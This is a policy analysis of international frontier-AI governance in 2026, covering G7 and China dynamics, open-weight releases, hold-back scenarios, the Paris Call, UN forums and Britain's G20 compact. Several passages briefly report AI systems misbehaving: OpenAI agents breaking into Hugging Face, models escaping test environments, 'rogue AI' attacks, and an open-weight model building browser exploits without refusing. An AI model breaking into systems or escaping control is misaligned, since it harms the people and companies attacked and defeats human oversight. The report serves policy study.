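Most of the strongest American models run only on servers that their developers control, so the developer can refuse a request, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights instead, and they lose these controls over any copy that someone else downloads and runs.

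CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers without using Z.ai's service. A criminal group in any country could do the same if it could pay for the hardware. The largest models need a lot of hardware, but a great many people could still rent enough to run one, wherever it was published.

The safeguards on an open-weight model offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten tasks that required building working attacks on browser software. CAISI added that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals completely.

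Companies in G7 countries also use Chinese open models. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. He said that teams "from Japan to Africa" were building on them, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on one from Alibaba. A G7 ban on Chinese open models would therefore hurt many companies in member countries, while people elsewhere could still download them.

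American companies also publish model weights. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier in December, by Raschka's count. In September, Bessent said the United States needed more open-source models to counter China, ABC News reported. An agreement to keep dangerous abilities out of published models would have to restrain American companies too, and Beijing would have good reason to ignore one that exempted them.

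### How long holding back would protect anyone

Suppose that the G7 countries and their partners agree to hold back any model that can break into well-defended computer networks by itself. The example rests on four assumptions:

- An American developer reaches this ability today, and every member holds it back for 12 months.
- The best developers outside the agreement are 7 months behind and keep up their present pace.
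- One of them publishes its model's weights as soon as it has the ability.
- Nobody steals the members' model in the meantime.

The outside model appears after seven months, so the agreement protects people for seven months at most. For the remaining five months of the one-year hold, the members go without the benefits of their own model while attackers can already use a similar one. In general, the protection lasts for the holding period or the outsiders' lag, whichever is shorter. With a seven-month lag, extending the hold to five years would add no protection.

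| Outsiders' lag | Protection from a 12-month hold | Months of holding back after the ability is public |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 |
| 7 months | 7 months | 5 |
| 8 months | 8 months | 4 |
| 14 months | 12 months | 0 |

The weakest assumption is that outsiders would keep up their pace. Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, which would not work on a model that nobody outside its laboratory could use. If they needed another three months without it, the lag would grow from seven months to ten, and the protection would last three months longer.

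There is some evidence for an effect of this kind. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The source is a person familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. But copying explains only part of China's progress. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an opinion article by Imran Khalid, notes that Kimi K3 came out just 15 days after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute thought this left too little time for Moonshot to have built its model by copying Fable. (Fable had also been available for a short time in June.)

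A seven-month delay may reduce the risk of cyberattacks if defenders could use the withheld model in that time to repair the most important software, much as some organisations were using Mythos before Trump's June order. Attackers would then find less to exploit when a published version appeared. Preparing hospitals and vaccine makers for an engineered virus would probably take longer, so the delay would help less against that danger.

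If China joined and its developers held back too, the hold's success would depend on how far the best developer outside the agreement lagged behind the United States. All other countries together produced only 13 notable models in 2025, and some of those countries would be members, so that developer is probably well behind China. If it were 15 months behind the United States, the full 12-month hold would work.

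### Whether a club could grow to include China

Those who would start without China can reply that members could encourage outsiders to join them by making access to markets, chips or models depend on adopting the same rules.

Voluntary climate agreements tend to stay weak because a country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on imports from every country outside it. In his model, even a small tariff could hold a large group together. An outsider joins once staying out costs it more than complying would, and each new member enlarges the club's market, which makes staying out more expensive.

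Robert Trager and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting safety standards. Members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) emphasised rewards more. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI with other countries, while denying chips to those that might undercut the rules. The US-led coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed at Évian is a similar arrangement.

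The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for an agreement that began without China and later included it. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that had not joined. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined the following year and India the year after. Every UN member state eventually ratified the treaty, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

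The members of the Montreal Protocol used pressure and money to bring China in, and outsiders could detect violations by measuring the air. Ozone damage grows with the amount of chemical released, so an agreement among most producers prevented most of the damage even before China joined. AI is a harder case because a single developer that publishes a dangerous model can undo the restraint of all the others. China also took almost four years to join the protocol, several times longer than its present lag in AI.

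Chip restrictions are the strongest pressure the United States and its allies can apply today. New American limits on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on 19 November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Stewart also cites research in which China was more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions.

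This pressure may weaken with time. Kyle Chan judged that export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but had also spurred China to build its own chip industry. Chinese-made chips had nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas before 2023 the American company Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. According to Khalid, Beijing told its customs officers to block the chips. It was apparently willing to sacrifice a lot to avoid depending on American suppliers, so it might also refuse chips offered in return for accepting safety rules.

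Washington has also not used chip controls as the theory requires. American officials want the controls to keep China behind, and they have not named any safety measure that China could adopt to have them lifted, so the controls give China no reason to comply.

Market access provides less leverage over a company that gives its models away. The EU can fine a Chinese developer that sells a service in Europe, but it would struggle to find everyone who has downloaded a free model. Access to American models might be a stronger incentive for Chinese companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in China. But the two companies restrict it because a laboratory with better access could copy more.

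Pax Silica shows that a club led by the United States can grow quickly. Ten new partners joined at its June 2026 summit, and 35 countries, including the United States, signed a statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. However, Pax Silica has no safety rules for its members. Countries would be less willing to join a club that required them to delay their best models. Those that disliked its terms could also turn to WAICO and free Chinese models, so exclusion would hurt them less than Nordhaus' tariff would.

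### Which tasks need China

Governments could do some of the work on frontier risks without China, and would gain little by waiting for it.

| Task | Could it work without China? |
|---|---|
| Testing members' own models | Yes |
| Testing Chinese models | Yes, if they are open-weight or available online |
| Incident alerts among allies | Yes, for incidents that an ally knows about |
| Repairing software and guarding model weights | Yes |
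| Tracing misuse across several companies' models | Partly |
| Keeping a dangerous ability from spreading | Only for as long as China lags |
| Mutual restraint in developing stronger models | Only until the American lead is gone |
| Warning of an accident at a Chinese laboratory | No |

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is an example of testing without China. Britain and the United States published it on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so other governments had a few days' warning of what the model could do. But UK AISI and CAISI could run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had no power to delay its release. China could have given them fuller access or stopped the release.

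A framework without China could also deal with most accidents at American laboratories. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any Chinese involvement, and American law applies to OpenAI. Since new abilities have usually appeared first in American models, the members could study many new dangers before anyone else faced them.

A framework without China could trace some misuse, but probably not all of it. Khalid notes that in 2025 a group with suspected links to the Chinese state used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations, and that Anthropic caught it. He concludes that rules on what companies must detect and report will work only if the American and Chinese governments both write them. His example supports a narrower claim, because Anthropic found the group without Beijing's help. Chinese help would matter if the attackers moved to a Chinese service. Kyle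 Chan warned that a sophisticated group could divide its work between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw the whole plan. Companies in both countries would have to share information about suspicious customers to notice this.

Mutual restraint eventually requires China's participation. If American developers are seven months ahead, they can pause for up to seven months without falling behind, even if China carries on. To pause longer without giving up the lead, they would need to know that Chinese developers had paused too. Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress, but he wrote in September that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", ABC News reported. China's foreign ministry answered his essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing may be unwilling to join a slowdown with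 people who also want to hold it back.

Crisis notification needs to include China from the start, because people in China may be the only ones who know that a Chinese model has escaped its test environment. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to create could provide a warning that an alliance of democracies cannot.

### What evidence would change the answer

How far Chinese models lag behind American ones over the next year is probably the most important thing to watch. If American restrictions pushed the lag beyond 12 months and kept it there, G7 members could hold back a dangerous model for a year without China's cooperation, and the case for starting alone would be much stronger. If Chinese models stayed about three months behind on both private and public tests of dangerous skills, restraint without China would achieve very little.

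China's policy on releasing models matters almost as much. If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing their strongest models, fewer criminals could obtain them, although the Chinese state would still have them. Restraint by G7 members would then protect against terrorists for longer than against a rival government.

The best evidence that the club could grow would be a Chinese developer agreeing to the members' tests before release in return for chips or customers. The US government would first have to offer that bargain. If Chinese companies trained models near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips, the members would lose their strongest means of persuasion and have to rely on money and shared interests, as the Montreal Protocol's members partly did.

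## What the split has done to the prospects of a shared framework

Three years after the Bletchley summit, the main AI powers have signed many texts and set up several bodies, but they have no common rules on frontier AI.

| Text or body | Date | Convener | China's part | G7 members that signed or joined | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Britain | Attended and signed | All seven | No |
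| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Britain | Not a party | All seven | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Absent | All seven | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Attended, did not sign | All seven | No |
| International Network | November 2024 | United States | Not a member | Five directly, Germany and Italy through the EU | No |
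| Paris statement | February 2025 | France | Attended and signed | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | India | Endorsed | All seven | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | United Nations | Member | All seven, as UN members | No |
| WAICO | July 2026 | China | Founder | None | A treaty that sets up the body |
| Carolina Principles | 2 September 2026 | United States | Took part and endorsed | All seven | No |
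| Finnish-led call for human control | 21 September 2026 | Finland | Did not sign | Canada and Germany at least | No |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | France | Did not sign | Britain, Canada, France, Japan | No |

Only three of these texts have the backing of China and all seven G7 members: the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi Declaration and the Carolina Principles, which the Group of 20 (G20) agreed in September 2026. None of the three obliges anyone to test a model or report an accident. China has not signed any of the texts that describe such duties in detail, and the United States has not signed the ones written since Trump returned to office.

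### The New Delhi summit

The declaration from India's summit in February 2026 won very broad support but required little of its signatories. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations signed it, and it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. ThePrint (2026) named China, the EU and all seven G7 members among the signatories. The total later rose to 91, according to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) on Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site.

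The United States and Britain signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. China backed both texts, so its signature cannot explain the change. The content is a more likely reason for Washington. The New Delhi text stressed economic growth and respect for national sovereignty, while the Trump administration had seen the Paris summit as a step towards international regulation. Britain's choice is harder to explain, because it had complained that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity and then signed a declaration that Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as thin on commitments.

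### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French president's office, promises "a structured framework for cooperation" in three areas.

The first is evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would help testers in countries outside the International Network, including China, because they could read the published methods and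 compare their own results, though they would still not see the sensitive findings.

The second area is accountability. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. Their most concrete promise is to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. But this covers only operations the developer controls, not copies of open-weight models that other people run. The Call acknowledges the danger that people will strip the safeguards from such models, but doesn't ask developers to do anything specific about it.

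The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. What this requires depends on the country. Tanner and colleagues describe a US executive order of June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call, and they might be able to meet this commitment in the United States without changing much.

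The third area is incident alerts, where the language is softer. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and want a common way to classify incidents, but they see value only in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing alerts. Six weeks earlier, the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call, had agreed to create an incident channel. They had therefore gone further on this point than the signatories, although their channel also lacked detail.

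Governments made one promise of their own that would be fairly easy to check, which is to offer confidential channels for employees and others to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. On liability, they only recognise that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The complaint is fair, since the text sets no deadline and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Still, the Call is more specific about frontier AI than the statement France obtained in 2025, which China signed.

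### Who signed, and whether France invited China

The first reports listed six signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and said the statement was open to new endorsements and "being updated". The next day, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These three probably joined after Canada published its list. The Dutch page dates all nine signatures to 9 November, but 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published that day, described the British prime minister's part in the meeting without mentioning a signature.

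The evidence on whether Japan signed is conflicting. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for closer cooperation at the meeting but had not signed. That report fits the first list and may rely on it. The Dutch list is better evidence because it comes from a government that signed the text.

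The two lists also differ on companies. Canada named ten, while the Dutch named nine, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI without explanation. Neither list includes Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The French and Dutch versions name verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. Verification would matter a great deal in any agreement with China, but no version explains how governments would check on one another.

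Germany and Italy are on neither list of governments. But Germany had joined a similar appeal on 21 September, when the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a declaration that AI must remain under human control. More than 20 national leaders and the president of the European Commission supported it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. They asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluations and a study of an international oversight mechanism. Britain, France, Japan, the United States and China had not signed when the article appeared on 23 September.

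Canada was the only G7 country to sign both the Finnish and the French texts, although the two ask for much the same things. The Paris Call even cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the Finnish text. Le Monde Informatique cautioned that a government can decline to sign without opposing the principle, and some of these absences may reflect national pride or slow paperwork. China signed neither text, so no G7 government stayed away to avoid signing alongside it.

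It is not publicly clear whether France invited China to the November meeting. Stanciuc reported that China had not signed and that Bessent took part although the United States did not sign either. Accounts from the Canadian, Dutch and British governments do not mention an invitation to China. If France did invite China, its decision not to sign would count as another refusal of a detailed text, like the one in Seoul. Otherwise, France had moved from including China in 2025 to working without it.

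Nothing in the Call's wording would have kept China out. The Call does not mention democracy or like-minded countries, and Bahrain, a monarchy without competitive national politics, signed it. Beijing might object to the International Network's role or to outside evaluators examining Chinese models. But the text leaves safety standards to national authorities, which fits China's insistence on sovereignty.

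### The United Nations route

The United Nations avoids the quarrel over invitations because China and every G7 country are already members. At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, António Guterres asked for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future. (To vibe-code is to let an AI write software without checking its work closely.)

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU asked for a shared scientific baseline. At a meeting later that month, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants called the Dialogue the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and noted that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once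 more, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has three years.

Participants at that July meeting doubted that September's UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models and the reporting of risks to the financial system. This was a good forecast, since the main agreement in September came from Trump and Xi's own talks.

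The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. According to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, the heads of three AI companies told it that increasingly powerful systems might soon improve themselves, escape human control and threaten international security. Amodei said badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for worldwide regulation.

The Council can impose legal duties on every state, which no other forum in this dispute can do. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he opposed any global scheme to control AI, so a binding resolution had no realistic chance, even if the other four had wanted one.

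Guterres made another appeal on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). G7 leaders had already disagreed about this at the APEC summit a few days earlier, where Trump rejected global regulation and Carney asked for global governance. A week after Guterres's appeal, Britain proposed its own agreement, but through the G20.

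### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in the summer of 2026, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted countries to agree on global principles and standards to make AI development more transparent and safer, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish news report.

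He gave more detail on 30 November, when he proposed a "Manchester Compact". It has four parts, set out in EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026):

- People must be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong.
- Developers would disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent bodies would check that models are safe.
- Developers would guard their models against misuse.

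No other government had agreed to the compact when Burnham announced it. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to set out standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in December, after which Britain takes over the presidency.

The G20 had already agreed on a different approach at a ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. Every member, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles presented by the United States, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The Star reported that the principles urged members to avoid creating new regulators. Before the meeting, the United States aimed to persuade the G20 to build no new institutions for governing AI, according to the headline of The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

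The published text is milder than that description. In the G20 Research Group's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), ministers favour existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and want new regulation to focus on problems those rules cannot address. They call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies while leaving room for international discussions. The statement does not mention loss of control, dangerous abilities or incident reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said after the meeting that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely.

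The clause on sovereignty suited China too. The United States and China are rivals in AI, but neither wants foreigners writing rules for its companies. The Chinese government also remained hostile to American AI. In the same week, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology.

Britain endorsed the statement less than three weeks before Burnham asked the UN for global standards. The two positions are compatible if Britain relies on the clause about problems that existing rules cannot address. An AI agent that breaks out of a test in one country and attacks a company in another is arguably such a problem. But the United States planned for G20 leaders to formally adopt the principles in Miami, so Britain would begin its presidency with a newly adopted text favouring national control.

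An incident channel and measures against misuse should be the easier parts of the compact to agree on. Trump and Xi have already accepted an incident channel, and both governments say they want to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Independent safety checks would be much harder, because Beijing could object to foreign inspectors and Washington to any body that resembles an international regulator. Britain might get further by proposing that each country's own institute do the checking and publish what it safely can, as the Paris Call suggests.

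Domestic politics are also difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis by POLITICO, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, strains inside the British government and warnings from technology companies. Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did as the last British leader to chair the G20, when he brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The comparison makes the present plan look more promising than it is, because the governments Brown brought together had already lost a great deal of money and wanted to avoid losing more, whereas AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale.

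Burnham may have to choose between seeking consensus across the whole G20, which gives Washington and Beijing each a chance to weaken the text, and opening the compact to whoever will sign, the "coalition of the willing" in the Greek headline. G20 leaders have gone ahead without the United States before, adopting a declaration with passages on AI at Johannesburg in November 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But that declaration treated AI mainly as a means of development, and rules for frontier models would accomplish much less without the country that builds most of them. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) supports the British effort but concludes that it needs both the United States and China.

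### How much the quarrel over China explains

The dispute over China does not seem to be the main obstacle to a shared framework, because since 2025 the G7 governments have not agreed more easily when China was absent. The Évian lunch ended without binding commitments, the Finnish appeal split the members, and only four of them signed the Paris Call. The Hiroshima code, the best example of the seven agreeing on substance without China, dates from 2023.

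American opposition explains more of this recent record. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, stayed out of the Paris Call and used its G20 presidency to promote national control. Other governments have reason to hesitate over strict rules that would not apply to the strongest models, and those that want access to American models also have reason to avoid annoying Washington. Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July meeting reports that participants agreed American involvement would improve any forum's chances.

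The United States was not always opposed to a shared framework. Under Biden it backed every text from Bletchley to Seoul, though none was legally binding. A more willing American government would probably have kept the G7 together on testing and incident reporting after 2024, but the earlier texts give little reason to think the result would have been binding.

Governments have generally been reluctant to be bound under both administrations. Even the EU, which has gone furthest in legislating, in 2026 postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months. The delay is indirect evidence, because those obligations mostly concern uses such as recruitment, not the dangers of frontier models. But it shows that a government can favour strict rules and still postpone them when they begin to look expensive. China is also reluctant to be bound.

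Companies' influence is harder to measure because they have asked for different things in different places. Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported the American call for light regulation at Chapel Hill. Huang told reporters that governments should not regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm". Three weeks later, OpenAI's leadership asked the Security Council for worldwide rules, and in November the company signed the Paris Call. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants a few international rules for extreme dangers and little regulation otherwise. They also placed little burden on the company, since none of the texts was binding.

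Companies may have more influence over which countries join a framework than over whether one exists. At Évian, Amodei and Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition, which would probably exclude China. Constantin pointed out that the Trump administration's willingness to act alone against AI companies could undermine such a coalition, so even the arrangement the companies prefer depends on the US government.

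The disagreement over including China has had a narrower effect. It helps explain why governments share testing methods in a network without China and hold their broader discussions elsewhere. Kenddrick Chan and Alden, of LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards. Participants in the July discussion thought that Pax Silica and WAICO together might deepen the division. They also saw a risk that the United States and China would set different standards for AI agents. If that happens, a British institute and a Chinese one could test the same agent and disagree about whether it had passed, which would make a later agreement harder.

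The rivalry between the United States and China has hurt the prospects of a shared framework more than the G7's dispute over inviting Chinese officials to a summit. Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China won the AI race. An administration that believes this will resist any rule that might slow American companies, even if all seven G7 governments agree on whether to invite China.

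The dispute over invitations may have mattered most in 2023 and 2024, when the American government was willing to work on common testing and China had just signed the Bletchley Declaration. Fully including China at Seoul might have produced a common text on thresholds for dangerous models before Trump returned to office. It might equally have produced a vaguer text that Trump would have ignored. No G7 government was proposing binding limits at the time.
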